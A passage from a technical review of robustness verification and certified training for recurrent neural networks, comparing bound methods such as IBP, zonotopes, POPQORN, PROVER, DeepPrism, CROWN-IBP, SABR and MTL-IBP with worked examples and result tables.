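A short piece of the curve is nearly straight, so two lines can fit it closely. Making the interval five times as wide, from [0.4, 0.6] to [0, 1], makes the gap about 23 times as large. Zhang and colleagues say this is why all-frame perturbations are so hard to certify. Altering every frame widens the intervals, which enlarges the gaps, and larger gaps widen the intervals at the next step.

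The interval [−4, 0] comes from a worked example by Du and colleagues, which mistakenly omits the midpoint (c₁ + c₂)/2 from the output. Their range for the correct class's score is therefore [0.988, 1.370], which excludes the unaltered input's score of 1.995. With the midpoint included, the range is [1.762, 2.143] and the other class's range is [−1.536, 0], so the correct class still always scores higher. A program with the same omission would produce invalid proofs. Zhang and colleagues give the formula with the midpoint included.

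Error terms also accumulate. A review of 20 words, with 50 numbers per word, brings in 1,000 of them. Each LSTM step adds three more per unit if every product in the update gets one, so a 32-unit LSTM ends up with 2,920. Every step multiplies all the terms so far by the weights, so the work grows with the square of the review's length, while for IBP it grows only in proportion to the length.

### Planes for the gates

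An LSTM multiplies a gate by another changing quantity in two forms, σ(x)tanh(y) and σ(x)y, where x and y now stand for two numbers inside the cell. Each product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible values of x and y. A linear relaxation encloses that surface between two planes:

A₁x + B₁y + C₁ ≤ σ(x)tanh(y) ≤ A₂x + B₂y + C₂,

and likewise for σ(x)y.

For x in [−1, 1] and y in [0.5, 1.5], the product σ(x)y ranges from 0.134 to 1.097, an interval of width 0.962. The planes 0.231x + 0.5y ± 0.116 also enclose the product and are only 0.231 apart. They express the rest of the variation in terms of x and y, so it can still cancel with other terms. The gap depends on the slopes. With 0.25x instead of 0.231x, the planes would have to be 0.269 apart.

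Planes also keep the signs of opposing effects, so these effects can cancel. In the one-unit LSTM of the previous section, IBP overestimates the effect of a small change in h₁ on the memory c₂ by more than a factor of two. Bounds from well-chosen planes come close to the true effect as the radius shrinks.

A zonotope needs its two planes to be parallel. Backward substitution doesn't. It starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the final state, and replaces each coordinate of that state by its lower plane if the coefficient is positive or its upper plane if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of quantities from earlier in the calculation. Repeating this until only the frames are left gives

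margin ≥ C + Σₜ (λₜ·xₜ − ε‖λₜ‖₁),

where xₜ is the unaltered frame, λₜ holds the coefficients that remain on it, and ‖λₜ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The attacker's best move in each frame costs ε‖λₜ‖₁. An all-frame guarantee subtracts this amount for every frame, and a guarantee for one particular frame subtracts it for that frame alone.

The drawback is that each plane depends on the intervals for its own x and y, and computing tight intervals takes a backward pass from that point too. For n frames, these passes go through n(n + 1)/2 steps in total, which is 10 for four frames and 131,328 for a text of 512 words.

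### Three ways to find the planes

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended linear relaxation to LSTMs and GRUs. It searches for the planes by gradient descent, keeping each plane on its own side of the surface. The search is slow. On a server with 16 GPUs, computing bounds for 1,000 images took about four hours when an LSTM read each image in four frames, and a day when it read each image in 14.

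The bounds may also be loose. For the four-frame LSTM with 32 units, the average certified radius was 0.0202, while the attack that Ko and colleagues used needed an average change of 0.2546 to flip the label. With 14 frames, the two figures were 0.0099 and 0.3148. The ratio between them rose from about 13 to 32, though a weak attack may account for some of that.

Du and colleagues replaced the search with formulas. They distinguish nine cases for σ(x)tanh(y) and three for σ(x)y, according to where the intervals lie, and give a pair of parallel planes for each. They also tried a shortcut that encloses σ and tanh separately and multiplies the results, which introduces error three times instead of once. For an LSTM that read images in seven frames, the shortcut reduced the running time from 91 minutes to 21, but also the average certified radius from 0.0056 to 0.0031.

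Cert-RNN's main advantage over POPQORN on LSTMs is speed. With four frames and 32 units, its average certified radius was 0.0095 against POPQORN's 0.0093, but it took 29 minutes instead of 552. The Cert-RNN paper's most prominent LSTM timing, 2.66 minutes against 46.78, is for a network that reads the whole image as a single frame, so nothing passes through the recurrence. Cert-RNN's gain in tightness was larger on plain recurrent networks. On film reviews, it raised the certified radius from 0.0091 to 0.0207 and cut the running time from 22 hours to 40 minutes.

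PROVER, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, uses a linear program to fit each plane as closely as possible to 100 random points on the surface without crossing any of them. The plane might still cross the surface between those points, so PROVER computes the largest violation exactly and shifts the plane by that amount. It has to check only a few places, because the largest violation can occur only at a corner of the rectangle or where certain derivatives are zero.

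This is PROVER's faster setting. The best plane for one product isn't necessarily the best for the final margin, so the slower setting adds four planes to the one fitted over the whole rectangle. It cuts the rectangle along its diagonals into four triangles and fits a plane to points from each. All five planes are valid over the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights for each input, for up to 100 rounds, to raise the margin that PROVER can prove.

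The adjustment helps most in deeper networks. When each of four frames could change by 0.01, it raised the share of images certified from 89% to 91% for a one-layer LSTM and from 65% to 95% for a three-layer one. These runs took 14.5 and 43.1 seconds per image, respectively. Longer sequences were harder to certify. With seven frames, even the slower setting certified only 63% of images for a one-layer LSTM.

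For speech, PROVER also needs linear bounds for the preprocessing, which squares the signal's frequency components and later takes logarithms. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the linear bounds for those two operations with plain intervals, the share of spoken digits that the faster setting certified at −80 decibels fell from 70% to 20%. Much of the benefit of tracking relations therefore comes before the first recurrent step.

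### Which frames the attacker may change

Ko and colleagues' formulas for POPQORN sum over every frame, and their largest experiment, the image experiment above, lets all frames change. Later papers describe this history inaccurately. Du and colleagues write that POPQORN cannot handle changes to all frames. Zhang and colleagues present POPQORN and Cert-RNN as defences against one-frame attacks, and their own RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against changes to several frames.

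| Verifier | How it finds its planes | Frames the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN, Ko and colleagues | Gradient descent | All in the main image test; one in the tests on pen strokes and on questions |
| Cert-RNN, Du and colleagues | Formulas for each case | One in the main tests; all in a smaller test on plain recurrent networks |
| PROVER, Ryou and colleagues | Linear program, then a weighted average | All, including the whole audio signal; one at a time in the comparison with POPQORN |

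That comparison with POPQORN used ten images, each cut into seven frames. PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN for each frame. Altering the first frame is the hardest case because the change passes through every later step. In that case, PROVER's two settings took 65 and 348 seconds per image, while POPQORN took 2,160.

In Cert-RNN's all-frame test, a plain 32-unit network with 14 frames had an average certified radius of 0.0127, less than half the 0.0270 for one frame. Some of the other results cannot be right. One network has a larger radius for all frames than for one, and another has 0.0044 as its mean, standard deviation and running time.

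### Intersecting a zonotope with a box

At v = −4, the lower of the two parallel lines for tanh on [−4, 0] is at −1.536, although tanh never goes below −1. A box would give the exact range, [−0.999, 0], but its bounds would not vary with the input.

InterZono, the method in RNN-Guard, computes both a zonotope and a box after each nonlinear function and uses the overlap of their intervals as the range for the next operation. In this example, the overlap is [−0.999, 0], which is 35% narrower than [−1.536, 0]. The zonotope still carries the relations between coordinates. The next pair of bounding lines or planes covers a smaller range, so the gap between them is smaller, and this benefit can build up over many steps.

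Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same trained networks, with every word open to change. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Network | Film reviews, zonotope | Film reviews, InterZono | Yelp reviews, zonotope | Yelp reviews, InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units | 6.80% | 14.81% | 15.67% | 27.37% |
| LSTM, 64 units | 5.79% | 10.58% | 14.32% | 22.60% |
| GRU, 32 units | 17.38% | 17.83% | 21.69% | 22.07% |
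| GRU, 64 units | 17.14% | 18.18% | 28.81% | 29.44% |

InterZono more than doubled the result for the smaller LSTM on film reviews, but it barely helped the GRUs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to LSTMs having more nonlinear functions. The extra box adds little computing time. Certifying all the film reviews in the test set took 73.7 seconds with InterZono and 73.8 with zonotopes for the 32-unit LSTM, although InterZono was about 20% slower on Yelp reviews.

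The paper does not state the radius for these results. The Yelp networks have the same clean accuracies as networks trained with the paper's own certified method, and those have certified accuracies of 66% to 68% at a radius of 0.03. If they are the same networks, the table must use a larger radius. The earlier doubts about this paper's certified figures also apply here, but both columns come from the same software, so the comparison may be more reliable than the individual numbers.

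### Flatter planes and split neurons

DeepPrism, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, introduced, finds both planes with one linear program. The planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a block with slanted ends. DeepPrism makes this block small in volume and in surface area by minimising

0.674 × (height at the centre) + 0.326 × (tilt),

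where the height is the distance between the two planes at the centre of the rectangle, and the tilt adds up how far each plane's corners lie above or below its own centre. The researchers chose the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001 and comparing the average margins.

Solving for both planes together gives the same pair as solving for each separately, because no constraint or part of the objective links them, although Lin and colleagues argue that the joint solution makes the planes work together. Using the height at the center isn't really new, because it is equivalent to PROVER's average distance when PROVER's sample points are spread evenly over the rectangle. The important change seems to be the penalty on tilt, which favors flatter planes.

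It makes a large difference when each product has only one plane on each side. The table shows the share of images certified when every frame can change by 0.012, with running times in brackets. The paper gives no unit for these times, which are presumably seconds per image.

| LSTM with 32 units | RNN-Guard | PROVER, one plane | DeepPrism, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frames, 1 layer | 40% (5.84) | 45% (1.47) | 83% (1.79) |
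| 4 frames, 3 layers | 20% (17.71) | 25% (4.56) | 59% (5.25) |
| 7 frames, 1 layer | 7% (10.89) | 14% (2.70) | 53% (3.03) |

The gains are smaller elsewhere. On spoken digits at −80 decibels, DeepPrism certified 72% and PROVER 70%. On film reviews, the figures were 84% and 77% at a radius of 0.05, but 28% and 27% at 0.09. RNN-Guard's results in these tests look unreliable, because the same five percentages (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) appear in the same order for both spoken digits and film reviews, at unrelated radii.

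Once a verifier combines several planes, how it fits each one matters much less. Lin and colleagues found DeepPrism only slightly better than PROVER in that setting, and slower. How the verifier divides the rectangle matters more. For a two-layer LSTM and a radius of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72% of images with PROVER's four triangles, 93% with four smaller rectangles and 96% with sixteen, with running times of 16.87, 19.74 and 38.69 respectively.

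*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits the problem into cases instead of combining planes. The method starts with POPQORN's bounds and lets every frame change. If the proof fails, it picks a neuron whose input interval [l, u] contains zero, treats [l, 0] and [0, u] as separate cases, and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each. It certifies the input only if the proof succeeds in both cases.

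For tanh on [−2, 2], the parallel lines are 0.565 apart. Splitting the interval at zero halves that to 0.283. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, the split removes the gap because ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero.

Splitting ten neurons in turn can produce 1,024 cases, so the choice of neurons matters. Lin and Hong rank them with SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the score of the correct class. They keep a fixed share of the highest-ranked neurons and split them in time order, up to a maximum depth. An early split can tighten the bounds at every later step. In their illustrative example, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and a competing class has an upper bound of 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron at the first step changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and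 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds in both cases.

The experiments used plain recurrent networks on pen strokes and on images reshaped into sequences. Splitting certified more inputs than the unsplit bounds did, and the extra running time grew with sequence length and splitting depth. The networks had no gates, so these tests don't show how well splitting would work on an LSTM, where gates multiply other values.

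### Checking a network and training one

The tests on images used at most 14 frames, while a text can have hundreds of words. Xie and Alanwar compared boxes, zonotopes and CROWN at increasing distances between the altered word and the readout, the layer that turns the final state into class scores. CROWN, a method for ordinary layered networks, uses the same kind of backward substitution as POPQORN. Boxes are fast but do badly when the altered word is far from the readout. A single CROWN bound took 160 to 181 seconds.

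At that speed, computing one bound for each of 200 reviews would take nine or ten hours, which is tolerable for a final check. But one pass through the 39,000 training reviews in the film dataset would take 72 to 82 days, and training usually needs many passes. PROVER's slower setting would take six and a half days per pass even if bounding a review took no longer than bounding a four-frame image.

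Zonotopes are just fast enough to train with. The table shows how long one pass through the film reviews took Zhang and colleagues with 32-unit networks.

| Training method | Plain recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 45.7 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Certified, with InterZono | 40.7 seconds | 58 minutes |
| Certified, with Cert-RNN | 245 seconds | 4 hours |

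InterZono is slightly faster than PGD on the plain network. On the LSTM, it takes about 370 times as long as ordinary training, which suggests that the gates' products account for most of the training time. On the much larger Yelp dataset, one InterZono pass with the LSTM took almost 13 hours, compared with 140 seconds for ordinary training.

A proof of safety depends only on the final weights and the final check, so training and verification can use different bounds. Du and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network for toxic comments with IBP and then checked it with Cert-RNN. Its average certified radius for one altered word was 0.0416, about twice the 0.0205 for a network with ordinary training. (Elsewhere in the paper, the corresponding figures are 0.0428 and 0.0332, a much smaller improvement.)

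## Turning bounds into a training loss

Checking a network on an input requires only the sign of its lowest possible margin. Training also requires the gradient of that margin, which is how much it would change if each weight changed slightly. The interval rules consist of additions, multiplications, absolute values, minima, maxima and increasing functions, so the software that differentiates ordinary networks can also differentiate the bounds.

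### The certified loss, step by step

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, worked out the standard method for image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues extended it to LSTMs. For a sequence x₁, …, xₙ with correct label y, one update goes as follows:

1. Choose the current radius ε and mixing weight κ.
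2. Give every frame the interval [xₜ − ε, xₜ + ε], and start from the exact state h₀ = 0.
3. For t = 1 to n, apply the interval rules to the recurrent cell to get the interval for hₜ.
4. Carry the last interval through the output layer. Take the lowest score for the correct class and the highest score for every other class.
5. Put these scores into the cross-entropy loss. The result is the certified loss.
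6. Run the unaltered sequence through the network to get the clean loss, and compute (1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × certified loss.
7. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, working back from step n to step 1, and update the weights.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes and mⱼ is the margin over class j. It decreases as the correct score rises and increases as any other score rises, so the scores in step 4 give a loss at least as large as the loss on any allowed input, even if no single input produces all of those scores.

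Suppose a two-class network gives the unaltered sequence a score of 1.6 for the correct class and 1.0 for the other, with intervals of [1.2, 2.0] and [0.5, 1.5]. The clean loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 0.437. The worst scores are 1.2 and 1.5, so the lowest margin is −0.3 and the certified loss is ln(1 + e^0.3) = 0.854. With κ = 0.5, the training loss is 0.5 × 0.437 + 0.5 × 0.854 = 0.646.

Dividing the mixture by κ gives an upper bound on the worst loss, in this case 1.29, because the clean loss is never negative. Without the division, the clean loss can bring the mixture below the worst loss.

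Subtracting the output weights before bounding the margin, as in the section on intervals, can give a smaller certified loss than step 4. Suppose the final state has two coordinates, each with radius 0.5. The correct class weights them by 0.6 and 0.2, and the other class by 0.7 and −0.3. The two scores then have radii of 0.4 and 0.5, as in the example, so the margin has a radius of 0.9. Subtracting the weights first gives −0.1 and 0.5, which reduces the margin's radius to 0.3. The margin's lower bound is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which proves the label safe and reduces the certified loss to 0.554. This bound is never looser than the one from bounding the scores separately, because |a − b| is never larger than |a| + |b|.

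Gowal and colleagues estimate that computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Jia and colleagues found that certified training took two to four times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of loss in RNN-Guard but compute the worst scores with InterZono, which is much slower on LSTMs.

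### What the gradient changes

A margin's lower bound is its centre minus its radius, so training can lower the certified loss by raising the centre or by shrinking the radius. In a recurrent network, one way to shrink the radius is to make the influence of earlier inputs decay faster.

In the three-frame example from the first section, the carry-over factor a starts at 0.8. With inputs (0, 0, 0.2), the final state is 0.2 whatever a is, so the clean loss has no gradient with respect to a. The lowest final state, 0.2 − 0.1(1 + a + a²), depends on a, and the certified loss has a gradient of 0.133 at a = 0.8. Gradient descent therefore lowers a. Once a is below 0.618, the lowest final state is positive and the label is safe against changes to all three frames, but the weight on the first frame, a², has fallen from 0.64 to 0.38.

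If the label depends on early frames, the loss on other training examples opposes this change. Jia and colleagues tested whether an LSTM could keep its memory under certified training. It had to tell whether the first and last words of a 3- to 10-word sequence matched, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other. After training on 4,000 examples, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. However, the task was artificial, the sequences were short, and the network needed 300 units.

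### Raising ε and κ gradually

At ε = 0, the certified loss equals the clean loss. Gowal and colleagues start there and slowly raise ε to its target, which they found necessary for stable training. They also raise the weight on the certified loss from 0 to 0.5. (Their κ is the weight on the clean loss, so it falls from 1 to 0.5. Here, κ is the weight on the certified loss.) The target ε may be larger than the one used for testing. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained digit classifiers at ε = 0.4 to test them at ε = 0.3.

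Without a schedule for ε, training can collapse to a network that ignores its input. Such a network is perfectly robust, and if it gives two classes equal scores, its certified loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the initial intervals are so wide that the lowest margin is −10, the certified loss is about 10, and shrinking all the weights towards zero reduces it quickly. Starting with a small ε keeps the intervals narrow while the network learns something useful, and the clean loss penalises a constant answer.

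Loose bounds alone can cause this kind of failure. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a digit classifier with IBP, widening every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with ω = 0.01 to 80.0% with ω = 1, 45.4% with ω = 3 and 13.4% with ω = 5, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

In a recurrent network, intervals that start too wide fill the whole range of tanh within a few dozen steps. Tanh is almost flat at the ends of that range (its slope is about 0.0002 at an input of 5), so the bounds pass almost no gradient back to the early steps.

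The evidence from an actual LSTM is less striking. Jia and colleagues build their boxes from replacement words and use ε to scale the boxes from zero to full size. They held ε, κ or both at their final values from the start of training and measured certified accuracy on 1,000 film reviews.

| Schedule | Averaged word vectors | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and κ both rise | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
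| Only ε rises | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Only κ rises | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Neither rises | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The LSTM did not collapse without schedules. The three results around 62% are too close to tell apart with 1,000 reviews. The only clear failure came from raising κ while ε was at full size. Perhaps the network first learns the weights it would learn in ordinary training because κ is small, and training on the certified loss then has to undo them because they produce very wide intervals. Raising κ may therefore be unnecessary, and it can be harmful if ε does not rise with it.

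Schedules mattered more in the word-matching task, where the LSTM got stuck in poor solutions if certified training began immediately. Jia and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs with the ordinary loss, then 50 more while raising ε to 1 and κ to 0.5, and then 17 at those final values.

### Starting weights and penalties

Better starting weights can make a long schedule unnecessary. Ordinary starting weights widen the intervals quickly because the absolute weights in each row of a wide layer add up to much more than 1. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a 2021 method by Shi and colleagues introduced starting weights and a penalty designed for IBP. Combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, these gave better results with shorter schedules. Kaulen and colleagues also tune a penalty on the sum of all absolute weights, a natural choice for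 IBP because the absolute weights determine how much the intervals widen.

These remedies were designed for layered networks, but a recurrent matrix also has to preserve memory. Suppose each row has 64 weights of equal size and random sign. To stop the box from growing, each weight can be at most 1/64 in size. But repeated multiplication by such a matrix shrinks a true change to roughly an eighth of its size at each step, so the network would start with almost no memory. A diagonal matrix avoids this conflict because its boxes shrink at the same rate as the true changes.

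### CROWN-IBP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to get tighter bounds early in training, when IBP is loosest, with less computation than full backward substitution. The method first runs IBP forward to get an interval for every quantity inside the network. It uses those intervals to place the linear bounds, then makes a single backward pass from each margin to the input. For a sequence, this gives a lower bound, m_linear, of the same form as in the previous section.

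The loss uses a weighted average of m_linear and IBP's own lower bound on each margin, m_IBP:

m = (1 − β) m_IBP + β m_linear,

and β usually falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises. Both bounds lie at or below the true lowest margin, so their average does too, and the resulting loss is a true upper bound.

For a text of 512 words, CROWN-IBP would need 512 steps forward and 512 back for each margin, instead of the 131,328 steps that full backward substitution needs. But the linear bounds at each step would depend on IBP's intervals, which in an LSTM with ordinary weights widen to their full range after a few dozen words. The linear bounds for later gates would then be nearly as loose as the intervals.

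Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP on image classifiers. For small colour photographs and a change of 2/255 of the pixel range, they kept β at 1 throughout. Compared with IBP under the same κ, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from 44.8% to 54.0% and clean accuracy from 61.5% to 71.5%. For digits at a radius of 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.0%. CROWN-IBP was also more stable when they shortened the schedule.

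### SABR

SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", avoids much of the looseness by bounding only part of the perturbation set. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, first run PGD to find a harmful input, then apply IBP to a small box around it. For a whole sequence, let x*ₜ be frame t after an attack on all frames, and let λ between 0 and 1 set the size of the box:

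x′ₜ = x*ₜ, clipped to within (1 − λ)ε of xₜ

small set = all sequences with every frame t within λε of x′ₜ.

The clipping keeps the small set inside S₂. The method is adversarial training when λ = 0 and ordinary IBP training when λ = 1.

In the three-frame example with ε = 0.1 and a = 0.8, PGD lowers every input by 0.1. With λ = 0.2, SABR's small boxes have centres (−0.08, −0.08, 0.12) and radius 0.02, and the lowest final state is −0.044. This is the true worst case, so the loss of 0.715 is correct. If a weaker attack misses the first frame, the first centre stays at 0, the lowest final state rises to 0.007, and the loss falls to 0.690. SABR's loss is therefore not an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and it can make an unsafe label look safe.

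Müller and colleagues show that in trained ReLU networks, a box's final size tends to increase more than proportionally with its starting size, so shrinking the starting box reduces looseness more than proportionally. The gain could be much smaller in a long recurrence. Xie and Alanwar found that intervals in the first layer of ordinary LSTMs grew by a factor of about 1.7 per word. At that rate, a box that starts at a tenth of the size reaches the same width only about four words later. Certified training would slow this growth, but SABR might still need a schedule to reach that point in training.

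In the original tests on image classifiers, SABR improved both clean and certified accuracy over earlier methods. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* reports a similar pattern in a 2025 test on variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. With boxes a tenth of the full size, the error on unaltered photographs fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, while the certified error fell only slightly, from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

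### MTL-IBP

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use a simpler combination. MTL-IBP attacks all frames together, computes the certified loss over the full set S₂, and adds the two results:

(1 − α) × loss at the attacked sequence + α × certified loss.

The weight α has the same role as κ, but the other term is the adversarial loss instead of the clean loss. De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training.

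Whether this total exceeds the true worst loss depends on α. In the first section's example, a weak attack gave a loss of 0.683, a loose verifier gave 0.744, and the true worst loss was 0.715. The total is 0.714 with α = 0.5, just below the true worst loss, and 0.720 with α = 0.6. Dividing the total by α always gives an upper bound, as with κ. SABR's loss cannot be corrected this way, because SABR never bounds the loss over the rest of the set.

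De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the margins inside the loss, and averaging the logarithms of the two losses. All three versions matched or beat the best earlier results on image benchmarks. They conclude that being able to move smoothly between the adversarial and certified losses matters more than the exact formula. A loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give a better network. Part of the reported progress may also come from tuning, since Kaulen and colleagues retuned these methods on image networks and found smaller gains than earlier papers had suggested. (The section on clean accuracy returns to this comparison.)

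The table compares the losses before any clean loss enters the mixture.

| Loss | What it bounds in a sequence | True upper bound? | Networks in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | All of S₂, with boxes | Yes | Image classifiers; later LSTMs, by Jia and colleagues |
| RNN-Guard | All of S₂, with InterZono | Yes, if the bounds are sound | Plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs |
| CROWN-IBP | All of S₂, with boxes and linear bounds | Yes | Image classifiers |
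| SABR | A small box around an attacked sequence | No | Image classifiers |
| MTL-IBP | All of S₂, averaged with an attack | Only after division by α | Image classifiers |

Since a proof depends only on the final check, SABR and MTL-IBP can still produce networks with valid guarantees.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bound and found that, contrary to what one would expect, tighter bounds mostly worked worse as training losses. They measured tightness on a network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. After certified training, they certified each network at a radius of 0.3 with the same bound used to train it.

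| Bound | Tightness | Varies continuously with the weights | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP with β = 1 | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

IBP also came first in four of the other five combinations of network and image dataset. hBox tracks exact linear relations but falls back on a plain interval wherever a ReLU's input can be positive or negative. For any fixed network, it certifies every input that IBP certifies, so it could never do worse than IBP if training always found the best weights. Where it does worse, the cause must be that training fails to find them.

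Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles, one of which is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For example, suppose a network with one weight w outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x can be anywhere in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is exactly 1, and IBP gives this bound. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two lines, whichever leaves less area between it and the upper line. The resulting bound on the output is 1 for w up to 0, drops to 0 just above that, and then climbs back to 1 as w increases to 1. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect the drop, so a small update can make the loss much worse.

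The other obstacle is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If only the first layer's weights move in a given direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while those of DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For four linear layers of width 100, the degree can be up to 18 million by Jovanović and colleagues' formula. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

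Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps separately from that of looseness. They modified the widening test described above so that the extra width varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern. This bound is always at least as tight as the one with constant widening, but it jumps. With ω = 1 and widely spaced jumps, certified accuracy was 81.8%, slightly above the 80.0% for constant widening. With jumps a thousand times as frequent, it fell to 57.0%. With ω = 1.5, frequent jumps reduced it to 11.3% in all four runs, while constant widening gave 77.3%.

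Zhang, Chen and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that linear relaxations restrict the weights too strongly. In their tests, as ε rose, one layer's weights stayed the same size or shrank under an older linear method but kept growing under CROWN-IBP. Both explanations may be partly right.

Networks also adapt to the bound used to train them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a digit classifier with IBP at a radius of 0.3. IBP then certified 89.3% of the test images, but CROWN, which is usually much tighter, certified only 34.7%.

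### Smoothing the loss

The strongest reply to the paradox so far changes how training searches. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights by its average over many nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σz), where z is random Gaussian noise.

Averaging turns a jump in the loss into a slope and makes shallow local optima less pronounced. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere if the original loss does not grow too fast. The noise level σ has to be chosen carefully. In one test, 0.000001 was too small to remove a bad local optimum, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

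The average can't be computed exactly, so two methods estimate it from random samples. PGPE needs only the loss value at each sample, while RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows certified accuracy on image networks. DeepPoly is mathematically the same bound as CROWN.

| Bound | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
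| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, training with the tightest bound gives the best results, which supports the view that optimisation causes the paradox. However, the advantage over ordinary IBP training is only 0.65 percentage points, and each update needs several bounds that take a lot of computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods.

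It is less clear how far this applies to recurrent networks. IBP's bounds remain continuous in an LSTM, but they are no longer simple functions of the recurrent weights, because every step reuses those weights. In the linear example, the radius after n frames is a polynomial in a of degree n − 1. With 50 frames, raising a from 1.0 to 1.1 makes the radius 23 times as large. IBP therefore loses some of its advantage where its bounds are loosest. Tanh and the gates also lack ReLU's sharp corner, so CROWN's particular jump may not occur. A direct test would train the same LSTM with boxes and with zonotopes. Zhang and colleagues compared RNN-Guard with five other training methods, none of them IBP.

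## Adversarial and certified training compared when every frame can change

Zhang and colleagues made the fullest comparison of adversarial and certified training for recurrent networks. They trained small text classifiers in six ways and tested them against an attacker who can alter every word vector at once. RNN-Guard, their own certified training method, had by far the highest certified accuracy. It also had the highest accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, though usually by a much smaller margin. But some of their figures contradict each other, as noted in the first section, which limits how much one can conclude about either kind of training.

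### Six training methods and twelve networks

The six methods were:

- ordinary training, with no defence
- adversarial training with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step and moves every coordinate by the full radius
- adversarial training with PGD
- POPQORN+, Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of the POPQORN verifier for training
- certified training with Cert-RNN's zonotopes
- RNN-Guard, which trains on InterZono bounds for the all-frame set

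On film reviews (about 39,000 for training and 4,800 for testing), the researchers trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with 32 and 64 units. On toxic comments, they trained only plain recurrent networks, using a balanced random subset and merging six kinds of toxicity into one label. On Yelp reviews (about 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing), they trained only LSTMs and GRUs. In both training and testing, the radius was 0.03 for both sets of reviews and 0.05 for toxic comments.

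The plain networks use 300-dimensional word vectors, while the LSTMs and GRUs use 50-dimensional ones because the graphics card had too little memory for larger vectors. At a radius of 0.03, an attacker can therefore move a word vector by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.52 in a plain network but only 0.21 in an LSTM or GRU, so results for different kinds of network are not directly comparable.

### Certified accuracy

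The table shows certified accuracy in percent when every word can change. A dash means that training ran out of time or memory.

| Network | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD | POPQORN+ | Cert-RNN | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain, 32 units | 0.00 | 3.27 | 49.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 65.29 |
| Film reviews, plain, 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.05 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 65.29 |
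| Film reviews, LSTM, 64 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.95 | – | 63.85 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 32 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 4.83 | 0.08 | 64.58 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.52 | – | 64.97 |
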